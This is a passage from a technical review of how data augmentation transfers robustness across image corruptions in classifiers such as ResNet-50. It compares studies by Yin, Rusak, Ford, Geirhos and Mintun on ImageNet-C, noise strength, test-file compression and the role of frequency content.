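Distance predicts error on fog fairly well across the 512 schemes but fails for one method, AutoAugment. Mintun and colleagues do not explain why.

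A more serious limitation is that the measure is a better guide to where training will help than to where it will hurt, because it can hardly ever predict a loss. If a scheme leaves some pictures almost unaltered, their feature shift is close to zero, so its nearest sample is at most about as far from any corruption as clean pictures are. By this measure, the scheme should do no worse than clean training. Yin and colleagues trained networks with noise that left many pictures nearly clean, yet the networks lost a great deal of accuracy on fog and contrast. Mintun and colleagues found that dissimilar transformations usually do little harm when the training set also includes a similar one, but Gaussian augmentation includes nothing similar to fog that could offset the damage.

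### A benchmark of dissimilar corruptions

If similarity between training and test corruptions explains much of the success of published methods on ImageNet-C, those methods should do worse on corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C. Mintun and colleagues built a second benchmark to test this. They adapted 30 new corruptions from image filters and noise generators available online, including warps, colour distortions, blurs and patterns that cover part of the picture. From these they assembled 100,000 candidate sets of ten corruptions, each with a baseline average error within 1 percentage point of the baseline's error on ImageNet-C. Without this restriction, the corruptions most distant from ImageNet-C might simply have been the hardest.

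Mintun and colleagues measured how far each new corruption lies from the closest one in ImageNet-C, comparing averages, and kept the ten types that contributed most to the distance. The ImageNet version of this set includes checkerboards, concentric waves, sparkles and the pattern of light refracted through water. They settled the selection procedure before looking at how any augmentation performed, so they did not pick corruptions to make a particular method perform badly.

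The table gives results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The first two columns show error in per cent, and the others are in percentage points. Correlated adversarial noise is Rusak and colleagues' method. DeepAugment alters images by disturbing the internal calculations of networks that convert one image into another.

| Training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on dissimilar set | Gain over baseline on ImageNet-C | Gain on dissimilar set |
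|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylised pictures | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Correlated adversarial noise | 48.8 | 53.9 | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian's error is 7.3 points higher on the dissimilar set, while the baseline's barely changes. DeepAugment with AugMix has the same increase but keeps more than half of its gain over the baseline, whereas Patch Gaussian keeps only about an eighth. Patch Gaussian and AugMix look equally good on ImageNet-C alone.

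The new set does not seem harder in general. Mintun and colleagues also tested five networks that do not rely mainly on augmentation, such as a vision transformer and a network trained on a huge collection of loosely labelled pictures. Three did better on the new set, one did about equally well, and one did 1.1 points worse.

On the CIFAR-10 version, Patch Gaussian's error rose from 17.0 to 23.8 per cent. One of the new corruptions is transverse chromatic aberration, the coloured fringes that a lens can produce. Mintun and colleagues report that the baseline's error on it was 42.9 per cent and Patch Gaussian's was 59.5 per cent. So even training with noise confined to part of the picture can cause a large loss, which would not have shown up in tests on ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C.

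Two results fit the explanation less well. Every method improved on blue noise sample, a corruption that resembles impulse noise but has dark pixels instead of bright ones. The measure probably overstates its distance, and leaving out this corruption and one other would change how the methods compare. Training on stylised pictures also lost much of its advantage, although these pictures do not look like any corruption in ImageNet-C. Mintun and colleagues suggest that this training mainly makes a network robust to altered texture, and that the new set of corruptions alters texture less often.

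Methods with more varied transformations generally kept more of their gain. For variety, *PRIME* (Modas, Rade and colleagues, 2021) combines random filters, smooth warps and random colour changes, each as unpredictable as its limits on strength and smoothness allow. A ResNet-50 trained this way, without added noise, reached 55.0 per cent accuracy on ImageNet-C, compared with 48.3 for AugMix and 38.1 for ordinary training. Modas and colleagues found a similar advantage on 100 ImageNet categories, which they take as a hint that their transformations cover a larger range of corruptions. But random filters can also produce something close to a blur, so part of the gain may come from similarity to the benchmark's four blurs.

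### The overlapping score

Minimal sample distance estimates likeness from features before a network has trained on the augmentation. Laugros and colleagues' overlapping score instead uses training results, averaging the recovered shares from corruption A to corruption B and from B to A.

Suppose the baseline keeps 50 per cent of its clean accuracy on both corruptions, and each specialist keeps 90 per cent on the corruption it was trained on. If training on A raises the figure for B to 70 per cent, the recovered share from A to B is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. If training on B lowers the figure for A to 40 per cent, the share from B to A is −0.1/0.4 = −0.25. The overlapping score is then 0.125, which suggests that the corruptions are slightly alike, even though training on A improves accuracy on B and training on B reduces accuracy on A.

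Laugros and colleagues got very similar scores for the ImageNet-C corruptions with ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, whose layers are connected differently, so the scores apparently reflect the corruptions more than the network. The noises, blurs, pixelate and JPEG overlap as a group, and all of them damage texture.

Laugros and colleagues chose the grey edges and the hidden square as test corruptions because neither overlaps with any of ImageNet-C's fifteen types. Like correlated adversarial noise, stylised pictures and DeepAugment made a network more robust to ImageNet-C but less accurate than an ordinary ResNet-50 on both test corruptions. AugMix helped slightly with the grey edges and made no difference with the hidden square. An overlap score of zero was therefore a reasonable sign that robustness might not carry over, even for networks that weren't used to calculate the score.

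In a follow-up, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, extended the comparison to 40 corruptions. Each corruption had a list of its overlapping scores with all the others, and a clustering algorithm grouped corruptions with similar lists. It produced six groups:

- spatial transformations
- blurs
- changes of lighting, including contrast and brightness
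- fine-grained artefacts, including Gaussian noise
- colour distortions
- a mixed group whose members overlap much less.

Blur and noise are in separate groups here, although they overlap within ImageNet-C. Training on either of two corruptions can help with the other, even when the two differ in how they relate to the rest of the list.

Laugros and colleagues had grouped the corruptions by transfer, so finding more transfer within the groups would prove little. They therefore checked the groups on 21 other networks, with various designs and training methods, by recording how much accuracy each network lost on each corruption. Across networks, the average correlation between the losses on two corruptions was 0.67 when both came from the same group and 0.10 when they came from different groups. A network that copes well with one blur will thus probably cope well with another, but its results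 on blur are a poor guide to how it will handle colour distortions.

### Likeness among kinds of noise

Noise types are alike enough that one might expect complete transfer among them, yet Geirhos and colleagues found practically none between salt-and-pepper and uniform noise. Siedel, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random p-norm Corruptions*, studied a whole family of noises that includes close relatives of both. The size of a change δ to a picture's pixel values is its p-norm:

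‖δ‖_p = (Σᵢ |δᵢ|^p)^(1/p)

Siedel and colleagues fix p and a maximum size, measured by the p-norm, then pick a random change to the image within that limit. With p = 2 the noise resembles Gaussian noise, and with infinite p it is uniform noise. A small p allows a few large changes among many small ones. For p = 0, they set a fixed share of the pixel values to 0 or 1, as salt-and-pepper noise does.

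Siedel and colleagues trained three types of network on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with small images. Robustness transferred well among all the noises with p above zero. Training with p = 0 gave high accuracy on that noise but lower accuracy on the others, and training on any other single noise did not work well for p = 0. However, they compare each network with the best one on the same noise, so these results do not rule out some gain over a network trained only on clean images.

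To see whether overlap between the noises could explain the transfer, they drew 1,000 random changes from one noise and counted how many fell within the limit of another. Noise with p = 1 largely overlapped with p = 2 noise at most strengths, while p = 0 noise almost never did. This agrees only partly with the idea that transfer depends on likeness. Infinite-p noise also overlapped fairly little with p = 2 noise, yet training with p = 0.5 or p = 1 protected a network against infinite-p noise better than training on infinite-p noise itself.

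The next table gives the change in error relative to clean training, in percentage points and averaged over the three networks. Negative numbers are improvements. "Other corruptions" are the 15 non-noise types on the extended benchmark list.

| Training noise | CIFAR: all p-norm noises | CIFAR: other corruptions | Tiny ImageNet: all p-norm noises | Tiny ImageNet: other corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
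| p = 0 | −9.0 | −0.7 | −4.1 | +0.1 |
| p = 0.5 | −10.6 | −1.7 | −4.4 | +0.5 |
| p = 2 | −11.9 | −1.2 | −3.0 | +0.8 |
| p infinite | −10.9 | −0.3 | −4.5 | +2.2 |
| Nine values of p | −27.4 | −5.0 | −14.7 | −0.5 |
| p = 0, 2 and infinite | −27.9 | −4.8 | −15.5 | −0.7 |

Training on a single noise helps far more with other noises than with other types of corruption, and on Tiny ImageNet it slightly raises the error on those other types. Training on mixtures of noises works better, though the mixtures also include stronger noise. Three well-separated values of p work as well as nine, which suggests that the other six add little new.

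### Held-out corruptions that are too familiar

Researchers who train a network on one set of corruptions and test it on another usually want to know how it would handle something unexpected. If transfer depends on likeness, the test corruptions must differ from the training ones in more than name. Speckle noise is a weak test for a network trained on Gaussian noise because the two are closely related. Speckle noise changes a pixel of brightness x to x + x · n, where n is a random value with standard deviation σ. A white pixel therefore receives Gaussian noise of strength σ, and a mid-grey one receives Gaussian noise of strength σ/2. Training on Gaussian noise of many strengths already covers these strengths, though not together in one picture. This fits the large gain on speckle noise that Yin and colleagues obtained from Gaussian augmentation.

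Mintun and colleagues extend this objection to all four extra corruptions that Hendrycks and Dietterich supply with ImageNet-C. Mintun and colleagues consider these too similar to the main fifteen to work as a separate test. The favourable leave-one-out results on CIFAR-10-C have the same weakness, because the training set still contained corruptions very similar to most of those left out.

*BIRD*, from 2025, still uses these extra corruptions. It trains teacher models on 15 corruptions and tests student models on speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturate. The students see only clean pictures in training, but they are also trained to match the teacher in how similar or different it treats those pictures. When the teachers trained on CIFAR-10 and the students on CIFAR-100, accuracy over clean and corrupted test pictures rose by 4.5 points on average. This closed 32.6 per cent of the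 gap to students trained directly on corrupted pictures, compared with 16.2 per cent for the next best method.

The comparison between methods is fair because none of the students received corrupted images during this training. But the teachers had been trained on Gaussian and shot noise, which closely resemble speckle noise, and on defocus blur, which resembles Gaussian blur. At least half of the test therefore measures how well a student inherits robustness to corruptions similar to those in its teacher's training. *BIRD* calls all four corruptions "out-of-distribution", which is accurate for the students but overstates how much the corruptions differ from the teachers' training data.

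Mintun and colleagues recommend treating corruptions like any other small data set, with separate groups for development and final testing that differ measurably as well as in name. For a network trained on noise, chromatic aberration or a hidden square would be a harder final test than speckle noise. Researchers can calculate the minimal sample distance to a candidate corruption before training, and so avoid a test that the training set already covers.

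## Why experiments with noise training disagree

Similarity between corruptions cannot explain why the same pair of corruptions gives different results in different experiments. Yin and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 lost 10 points on fog after training on Gaussian noise, while Rusak and colleagues found a loss of about 2. The difference must come from how the two groups trained and tested their networks, and they differed in almost every choice.

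| | Geirhos and colleagues | Ford and colleagues | Yin and colleagues | Rusak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 16 categories from ImageNet | CIFAR-10, ImageNet | CIFAR-10, ImageNet | ImageNet, MNIST |
| Network for photographs | ResNet-50 | Wide ResNet, InceptionV3 | Wide ResNet, ResNet-50 | ResNet-50, InceptionV3 |
| Training noise | Uniform, width up to 0.9, or salt-and-pepper on up to 95% of pixels | Gaussian, sigma from 0 to 0.1 or 0.4 | Gaussian, sigma from 0 to 0.1 (CIFAR-10) or 0.4 (ImageNet) | Gaussian, one sigma (best: 0.5) or a mixture |
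| Share of pictures without noise | One in eight, but grey and low in contrast | None | None | Half |
| Starting point | From scratch | From scratch | Apparently from scratch | Clean-trained network |
| Test files for ImageNet | Their own corrupted pictures | Corrupted in memory, and stored JPEG files | Corrupted in memory | Stored JPEG files |

"None" is slightly too strict for two of the studies. Ford et al. and Yin et al. draw a new sigma for each picture, between zero and a set maximum. When that maximum is 0.4, about one picture in eight gets a sigma below 0.05.

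### Two ResNet-50 experiments on ImageNet

The most similar experiments are those of Yin and colleagues and Rusak and colleagues, who both trained a ResNet-50 on Gaussian noise and tested it on ImageNet-C. For Yin and colleagues, the table gives accuracy in per cent and the change in percentage points. For Rusak and colleagues, it gives only the change, with a sigma of 0.5.

| Tested on | Yin: clean-trained | Yin: noise-trained | Yin: change | Rusak: change |
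|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise | 42.1 | 67.9 | +25.8 | +33 |
| Shot noise | 42.9 | 68.2 | +25.3 | +32 |
| Gaussian noise | 44.9 | 69.6 | +24.6 | +29 |
| Glass blur | 41.9 | 52.2 | +10.3 | +11 |
| JPEG | 66.3 | 70.0 | +3.7 | +9 |
| Elastic | 56.4 | 60.0 | +3.6 | +5 |
| Pixelate | 58.3 | 61.7 | +3.5 | +10 |
| Defocus blur | 50.2 | 52.9 | +2.7 | +8 |
| Zoom blur | 36.6 | 36.5 | −0.1 | +6 |
| Clean pictures | 76.2 | 74.3 | −2.0 | −0.2 |
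| Brightness | 69.8 | 66.9 | −2.9 | 0 |
| Contrast | 44.5 | 35.8 | −8.7 | 0 |
| Fog | 57.2 | 47.4 | −9.8 | −2 |

Yin and colleagues report an average gain of 6.5 points over the twelve corruptions, nearly all of it from the three noise types. The average gain over the other nine is 0.3 points, so noise training gave no general protection on that list. Rusak and colleagues gained 4.8 points on their twelve non-noise types, which add motion blur, snow and frost to these nine. Over the nine types in the table alone, their gain is 5.2 points, so the three additions don't explain the better result.

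The results also differ on corruptions other than fog and contrast. Without those two, the average gain is 3.0 points for Yin and colleagues and 7 for Rusak and colleagues, whose network improved more on every corruption in the table, including blur. Part of the gap comes from a general loss of accuracy in Yin and colleagues' network, which lost 2 points even on clean pictures.

Only the changes in accuracy from noise training are worth comparing, because the two clean-trained networks start from different levels on corrupted pictures. They are almost equally accurate on clean pictures, at 76.2 and 76.1 per cent, but score 57.2 and 45.8 per cent on fog, and 44.9 and 29.3 per cent on Gaussian noise. Only Rusak and colleagues used the benchmark's stored files, which have compression damage. Comparing changes removes the difference in starting level, but not every effect of the files.

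### The test files

Ford and colleagues tested the same two InceptionV3 networks, one trained on clean images and one trained with noise, on both versions of the benchmark. When the corruptions were applied in memory, noise training lowered accuracy from 60.0 to 54.0 per cent on fog and from 45.2 to 39.0 per cent on contrast. On the stored files, accuracy barely changed, going from 52.4 to 52.3 per cent on fog and from 35.9 to 35.8 per cent on contrast, according to the figures that Rusak and colleagues reprint.

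Compression lowered the clean-trained network's accuracy by 7.6 points on fog and 9.3 on contrast, but it lowered the noise-trained network's accuracy by only 1.7 and 3.2. This is probably because noise training also protects against compression artefacts. It raised accuracy on the benchmark's JPEG corruption, applied in memory, from 56.2 to 63.6 per cent. If so, the change in the fog score on the stored files combines a loss on fog with a gain on compression, and here the two cancel almost exactly. The in-memory figures better show how noise training affects accuracy on fog alone. Rusak and colleagues had a good reason to use the stored files, because the benchmark's makers recommend them for reproducibility, but this choice probably inflated their results on fog and contrast.

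The next table compares the ImageNet experiments by the change in accuracy after noise training, in percentage points. It shows this change for the three noise types, for the nine other types that all three groups tested, and for fog and contrast separately.

| Experiment | Network | Test files | Noise types | Nine others | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues, sigma up to 0.4 | ResNet-50 | In memory | +25.2 | +0.3 | −9.8 | −8.7 |
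| Rusak and colleagues, sigma 0.5 | ResNet-50 | Stored | +31 | +5.2 | −2 | 0 |
| Rusak and colleagues, five sigmas | ResNet-50 | Stored | +39 | +3.0 | −1 | +2 |
| Ford and colleagues, sigma up to 0.4 | InceptionV3 | In memory | +28.1 | +3.0 | −6.0 | −6.2 |
| Ford and colleagues, sigma up to 0.4 | InceptionV3 | Stored | +3.7 | +3.9 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Rusak and colleagues, sigma 0.4 | InceptionV3 | Stored | +19.7 | +5.1 | +1.1 | +2.0 |

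Ford and colleagues and Rusak and colleagues found similar gains on corruptions other than noise, although Rusak and colleagues describe the transfer that Ford and colleagues found as very weak. With InceptionV3 tested on the stored files, the gain on the nine other types is 3.9 points for Ford and colleagues and 5.1 for Rusak and colleagues. Over all twelve non-noise types, it is 4.0 and 4.9. Most of the difference in their overall averages comes from the noise types, where Ford and colleagues gained 28 points when the corruptions were applied in memory but only 4 on the stored files.

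On the strongest Gaussian noise, the noise-trained network of Ford and colleagues classified 57 per cent of pictures correctly when the noise was added in memory, but only 10 per cent when the noisy pictures were loaded from compressed files, although a person can hardly tell the two versions apart. Ford and colleagues attribute the drop to compression artefacts. The networks of Rusak and colleagues do well on the same compressed pictures, and neither group explains why. Rusak and colleagues trained with a fixed noise strength, included clean pictures in every batch and fine-tuned their networks, and any of these choices could be responsible.

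The difference between stored and in-memory test images does not explain the whole gap between the ResNet-50 experiments. In Ford and colleagues' test, switching between the two changed the average gain on the nine types by only 0.9 points, far less than the 4.9-point gap between Yin and colleagues' result and that of Rusak and colleagues. Lopes and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with noise over the whole picture and tested it on the stored files. They also reduced the error on non-noise corruptions much less than Rusak and colleagues did. Their errors on fog and contrast rose only slightly, which again suggests that the large losses on these two are specific to the in-memory tests.

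### Noise strength

Noise strength is the possible cause with the best direct evidence, because Rusak and colleagues changed sigma and kept the rest of their recipe the same. One of their settings mixed five sigmas that average 0.204, almost exactly the average of 0.2 in the recipe of Yin and colleagues. This mixture gained 3.0 points on the nine non-noise types, compared with 5.2 for a fixed sigma of 0.5, so the stronger, fixed noise may explain about 2 of the 4.9 points in the gap. If ResNet-50 responds to compression as InceptionV3 does, file compression explains about 1 more. That leaves roughly 2 points for everything else, including the clean pictures and the fine-tuning. This rough calculation assumes that the effects simply add up.

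Differences in noise strength do not explain why the results on fog and contrast disagree. The mixture has about the same average strength as the noise Yin and colleagues used, but training on it lowered accuracy by 1 point on fog and raised it by 2 points on contrast, while their training lowered accuracy by 10 and 9 points.

Rusak and colleagues also use strength to explain the failures that Geirhos and colleagues found, calling the noise in those experiments "vastly higher" in severity. Geirhos and colleagues cut the contrast of the picture to 30 per cent before adding noise, which makes the noise stronger relative to the picture than its standard deviation suggests. Uniform noise of width w has a standard deviation of w/√3, so their greatest width, 0.9, gives 0.52 before clipping, about the strength that Rusak and colleagues recommend. Dividing by 0.3 to account for the reduced contrast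 gives a comparable strength at full contrast of about 1.7.

| Width of uniform noise | Standard deviation | Comparable value at full contrast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| 0.6 | 0.35 | 1.15 |
| 0.9 | 0.52 | 1.73 |

By this measure, the noise at the three greatest widths is stronger than the best sigma of Rusak and colleagues, in one case more than three times as strong. Each width was equally likely in training, as was no noise, so five pictures in eight had milder noise or none. The objection is therefore only partly right for uniform noise. It fits salt-and-pepper noise better, because even at the mildest level, with 10 per cent of pixels replaced, the standard deviation is about 0.16, comparable to 0.53 at full contrast.

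Nobody in these studies repeated the experiment of Geirhos and colleagues with weaker noise, so the objection is plausible but untested. The two groups also measured different things. Most of the tests by Rusak and colleagues could show a partial gain, while the noise tests by Geirhos and colleagues could not.

### Greyscale and low contrast

Geirhos and colleagues converted the pictures to grey and reduced their contrast for both uniform and salt-and-pepper noise, so this preparation cannot directly explain the failure to transfer between the two. It does make other results in their grid harder to interpret. If a network trained on "uniform noise" does well on greyscale or low-contrast pictures, the reason may be that it trained on them. If it does badly on ordinary colour pictures, the reason may be that it never saw colour in training, and not the noise. Separating these effects would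 require one network trained on grey pictures at 30 per cent contrast without noise, and another trained on noisy colour pictures at full contrast.

### The share of clean pictures

Rusak and colleagues left half of each batch clean but do not report a comparison with other shares, so their paper does not show how much this choice contributed to transfer.

*The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, from January 2026, varies the share of training pictures that are corrupted. It describes ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise, salt-and-pepper noise or Gaussian blur in 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of the pictures. Each setting has ten training runs, which is unusually careful for this literature. When every test picture had the corruption used in training, corrupting 10 per cent of the training pictures was enough for most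 of the improvement, and for blur 5 per cent was enough. Higher shares hardly reduced the loss on corrupted pictures and generally raised the loss on clean ones, most of all with the stronger corruptions.

A network can therefore learn a corruption from a small minority of its training pictures, so keeping half of them clean should lose little. This makes the recipe of Rusak and colleagues look sensible and adding noise to every picture look wasteful. But these results cover only clean pictures and the corruption used in training, so they don't show how a network trained on noise handles fog.

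The best evidence that clean pictures affect transfer comes from blur experiments by Vasiljevic and colleagues. Training only on strongly defocused pictures lowered accuracy on motion blur, and adding sharp pictures to the training set prevented nearly all of that loss. The same may well hold for noise, though noise leaves fine detail in the picture that strong defocus removes.

Including clean pictures in training does not guarantee transfer to other corruptions. Dodge and Karam left half of each batch clean and fine-tuned an existing network, much as Rusak and colleagues did, but found hardly any transfer from noise to blur. Their networks had far fewer training pictures. Nearly clean pictures do not always prevent losses either. In the CIFAR-10 experiment of Yin and colleagues, half the training pictures had noise with a sigma below 0.05, but the network lost 18 points on fog.

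Geirhos and colleagues came close to testing the effect of the share of noisy pictures in training. They trained networks on uniform noise for half of the pictures and one other condition for the rest. The other conditions apparently included ordinary colour pictures. They concluded that mixing in other conditions did not generally help, but these networks were trained for longer, which makes even this conclusion uncertain.

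### Fine-tuning and the timing of the noise

Rusak and colleagues state that training from scratch with noise gave worse results than fine-tuning, but they don't report how much worse, or whether the difference appeared on fog, on noise or on every corruption. The two procedures differed in learning rate, which sets how far each step changes the network, as well as in starting point. Training from scratch began with a rate of 0.1 and fine-tuning with 0.001. Once fine-tuning had settled, Rusak and colleagues cut its rate tenfold and found this "highly beneficial".

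Some of their gain may come from extra training, because the baseline is the published ResNet-50, whereas the noise-trained network had 30 to 90 additional passes through the data. InceptionV3's accuracy on clean pictures rose from 77.2 to 78.1 per cent after fine-tuning with a sigma of 0.4, which suggests that the extra training may have helped. In Ford and colleagues' experiment, which trained both the baseline and the noise-trained network from scratch, noise lowered clean accuracy from 75.9 to 74.2 per cent. Comparison with a network fine-tuned for equally long on clean pictures alone would show how much the noise itself added. The extra training is unlikely to have had a large effect on ResNet-50, whose clean accuracy did not rise.

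Two papers from 2026 suggest that the timing of noise during training may matter. In one, Wiemann and colleagues alternated noisy and clean passes and showed that noise need not be present throughout training. None of the four studies here used such a schedule.

The other paper, *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), studied ordinary training without added noise. It compared each layer's response to a clean picture with its response to a corrupted version. In the early layers, which respond to simple features such as edges and texture, the two responses were most similar near the start of training and then became less similar. In deeper layers, the similarity did not steadily decline.

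Yang and colleagues then froze the early layers of a ResNet-50 early in training and let the rest of the network continue to learn. Accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2 to 42.5 per cent. In a second method, they reset the early layers to a state saved earlier in training and let them change only slowly from there, which gave 43.1 per cent. These gains of 3.3 and 3.9 points, achieved without any corrupted training images, are 32 and 38 per cent of the overall gain that Rusak and colleagues obtained from Gaussian noise.

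The stage of training at which noise is introduced could matter. Noise added from the first step acts while the early layers are still changing quickly, whereas fine-tuning with noise acts on layers that have already settled. Yang and colleagues do not test this, and their results do not clearly favour either schedule. If early layers lose robustness late in training, noise might help most then, by restoring it, or earlier, by preventing the loss.

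### The network

Rusak and colleagues used the same recipe on two architectures and got nearly the same transfer. At a sigma of 0.5, the gain on the nine non-noise corruption types was 5.2 points for ResNet-50 and 5.4 for InceptionV3. The network seemed to matter more when every training picture had noise. With the same range of sigma, Ford and colleagues gained 3.0 points with InceptionV3 on test images corrupted in memory, and Yin and colleagues gained 0.3 with ResNet-50. The losses on fog and contrast were also smaller with InceptionV3. The two groups may have differed in other training settings, so the network may not be the cause.

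A third architecture, DenseNet121, improved less. It has about 8 million adjustable parameters, compared with 26 million for ResNet-50. Rusak and colleagues fine-tuned it with their adversarial noise instead of plain Gaussian noise, and its accuracy on non-noise corruptions rose from 44.0 to 46.8 per cent. That is a gain of 2.8 points, compared with 5.4 for ResNet-50 under the same method. Transfer occurred in all three networks, but the amount in one network is a poor predictor of the amount in another.

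All four studies used convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole picture, and trained them on a single labelled collection. A vision transformer has no such filters beyond its division of the picture into patches. The one that Wiemann and colleagues fine-tuned did improve on ImageNet-C, so the benefit is not confined to convolutional networks. Because they used an alternating schedule, their result does not show whether a transformer would lose accuracy on fog under the recipe of Yin and colleagues. Some models are pretrained on very large collections of pictures from the web, which probably contain many grainy, hazy and blurred photographs, so a "clean-trained" baseline of that kind would probably have been trained on some of the corruptions in the test.

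## Whether frequency content is enough to predict transfer

The training recipe affects how much accuracy a network loses on fog and contrast, while the frequency hypothesis is meant to explain why the losses occur on those two corruptions. If a corruption's spectrum determines transfer, training on noise with the same spectrum as fog should improve accuracy on fog. When Yin and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, accuracy on fog fell at every severity.

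### Noise with the spectrum of fog

They measured how strongly fog typically changes each wave in a picture, then generated random noise with the same strength at each frequency:

δ = Σ z[u, v] · U[u, v]

Here U[u, v] is the wave with u cycles across the picture and v cycles down it, and z[u, v] is a normally distributed random number with mean zero and a standard deviation that matches the typical size of fog's change to that wave. The table gives accuracy on fog in per cent.

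| Fog severity | Clean-trained | Trained on fog noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.1 | 90.9 |
| 2 | 94.8 | 87.3 |
| 3 | 94.0 | 81.2 |
| 4 | 90.7 | 71.8 |
| 5 | 74.3 | 46.3 |

The average loss is 14.5 points, not much less than the 18 points lost after Gaussian augmentation. Yet the Fourier heat map shows that training on fog noise made the network more robust to single low-frequency waves. A network can therefore be robust to the waves in fog one at a time and still perform poorly on fog. This is a serious problem for the hypothesis because much of its evidence comes from heat maps.

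Corruptions with matching spectra can still differ, because a spectrum gives the average strength of each wave but not the position of its stripes. It therefore doesn't determine what shapes the waves form together or how they line up with the underlying picture. For example, apart from clipping, lowering the contrast by 85 per cent and raising it by 85 per cent change each pixel by the same amount in opposite directions, so the two changes have identical spectra even though the first makes the picture faint and the second makes it harsh.

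Fog noise also leaves the picture's contrast intact, whereas fog at the highest severity blends 40 per cent of the picture with 60 per cent of a cloud. Suppose, for example, that the picture and the cloud are unrelated and have the same energy S at some frequency. Fog then leaves 0.16S of the picture's energy and adds 0.36S from the cloud. The difference between the foggy picture and the original has energy 0.36S + 0.36S = 0.72S, so the matching fog noise adds 0.72S to the picture's full energy S. The ratio of picture energy to added energy is therefore about three times as high in fog noise as in fog.

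This may explain why training on fog noise is poor preparation for fog, but not why it does harm. A network trained on fog noise may learn to rely less on all broad variation, including what is left of the faded picture. Training one network on full-contrast pictures with an added cloud, and another on faded pictures without a cloud, would help separate the causes.

Saikia and colleagues took a network trained with AugMix on 100 ImageNet categories and fine-tuned it for 15 passes with contrast changes in place of the usual AugMix operations. Its error fell on fog, frost and brightness, none of which was in the fine-tuning. Average error on corrupted pictures fell from 40.9 to 39.1 per cent, and error on clean pictures stayed at 11.8 per cent. They argue that this result challenges the view that training on low-frequency changes can't help with other low-frequency corruptions.

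Contrast changes and fog noise both have most of their energy at low frequencies, but training on one raised accuracy on fog, while training on the other lowered it. The experiments used different images, networks and training recipes, so the comparison is not exact, but a rule based on the spectrum alone seems unlikely to explain both results.

### The asymmetry between fine and broad variation

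Yin and colleagues suggest that low-frequency corruptions are harder to train against because natural images have most of their energy at low frequencies. A network can learn to ignore fine detail with little loss, but it would lose much of the picture if it ignored broad variation. In support, they point out that accuracy drops much faster when a filter removes low frequencies than when it removes high ones.

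The linear filter used earlier to explain noise training shows the same asymmetry. With white noise, it could discard the fine waves and keep the broad ones. If the noise has a spectrum of the same shape as the picture's, its energy is a constant k times the picture's at every frequency, and the best gain is 1/(1 + k) throughout. The filter then makes the picture and the noise fainter by the same factor, so it can't separate them.

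The asymmetry argument is a good reason to expect little gain from fog noise, but it doesn't predict a loss of 28 points at the highest severity. It also assumes that energy measures usefulness, which isn't always true.

In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied tasks, including the classification of tissue samples, fabrics and types of ground, in which the categories depend mainly on fine patterns, while the lowest frequencies often carry shading and other features of the background. They removed increasing numbers of low-frequency components from the training and test pictures and trained a new network each time.

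Removing only the lowest-frequency component from the ground pictures raised clean accuracy from 69.0 to 76.0 per cent, averaged across six settings of one training algorithm. On the texture tasks, removing low frequencies improved accuracy on fog at the lowest severity by up to 40 per cent. On CIFAR-10, removing them raised clean accuracy by only 0.6 points and did not produce a similar gain on fog.

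These networks had relied on the broad components even though the finer ones were more useful, and they did better once the broad ones were removed. The asymmetry therefore seems to hold for pictures of objects, whose overall shape matters, but not for images in general. The method also removes part of the fog from the test pictures, so the gain doesn't show that a network can learn to ignore broad variation that is still present.

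### Filters in place of noise

Training on noise may both shift a network towards low frequencies and accustom it to grain. Yin and colleagues separated these effects by placing the filters mentioned earlier in front of a network during both training and testing.

The low-pass filter keeps only waves with at most seven cycles in each direction on CIFAR-10, and at most 22 on ImageNet. The high-pass filters are much milder. They remove only the average brightness and any wave whose stripes are exactly vertical or horizontal. The table gives the change in accuracy from the clean-trained baseline, in percentage points.

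| Tested on | CIFAR-10: low-pass | CIFAR-10: high-pass | CIFAR-10: Gaussian noise | ImageNet: low-pass | ImageNet: high-pass | ImageNet: Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures | −3.9 | −2.5 | −2.6 | −5.4 | −1.2 | −2.0 |
| Shot noise | +6.7 | −14.0 | +24.6 | +6.0 | −4.6 | +25.3 |
| Impulse noise | +5.7 | −18.1 | +28.8 | +5.3 | −4.7 | +25.8 |
| Glass blur | +30.9 | −9.4 | +23.7 | +18.1 | −7.3 | +10.3 |
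| Defocus blur | +6.1 | −9.7 | −0.9 | +7.8 | −6.1 | +2.7 |
| Zoom blur | +9.4 | −15.3 | +1.2 | +5.1 | −8.4 | −0.1 |
| Motion blur | +5.3 | −8.7 | −3.6 | – | – | – |
| JPEG | +4.0 | −16.1 | +10.7 | −9.4 | −2.4 | +3.7 |
| Brightness | −5.0 | −2.2 | −2.5 | −7.6 | −0.5 | −2.9 |
| Fog | −8.1 | −1.9 | −18.0 | −16.8 | +7.4 | −9.8 |
| Contrast | −13.1 | −4.2 | −25.2 | −9.8 | +4.6 | −8.7 |

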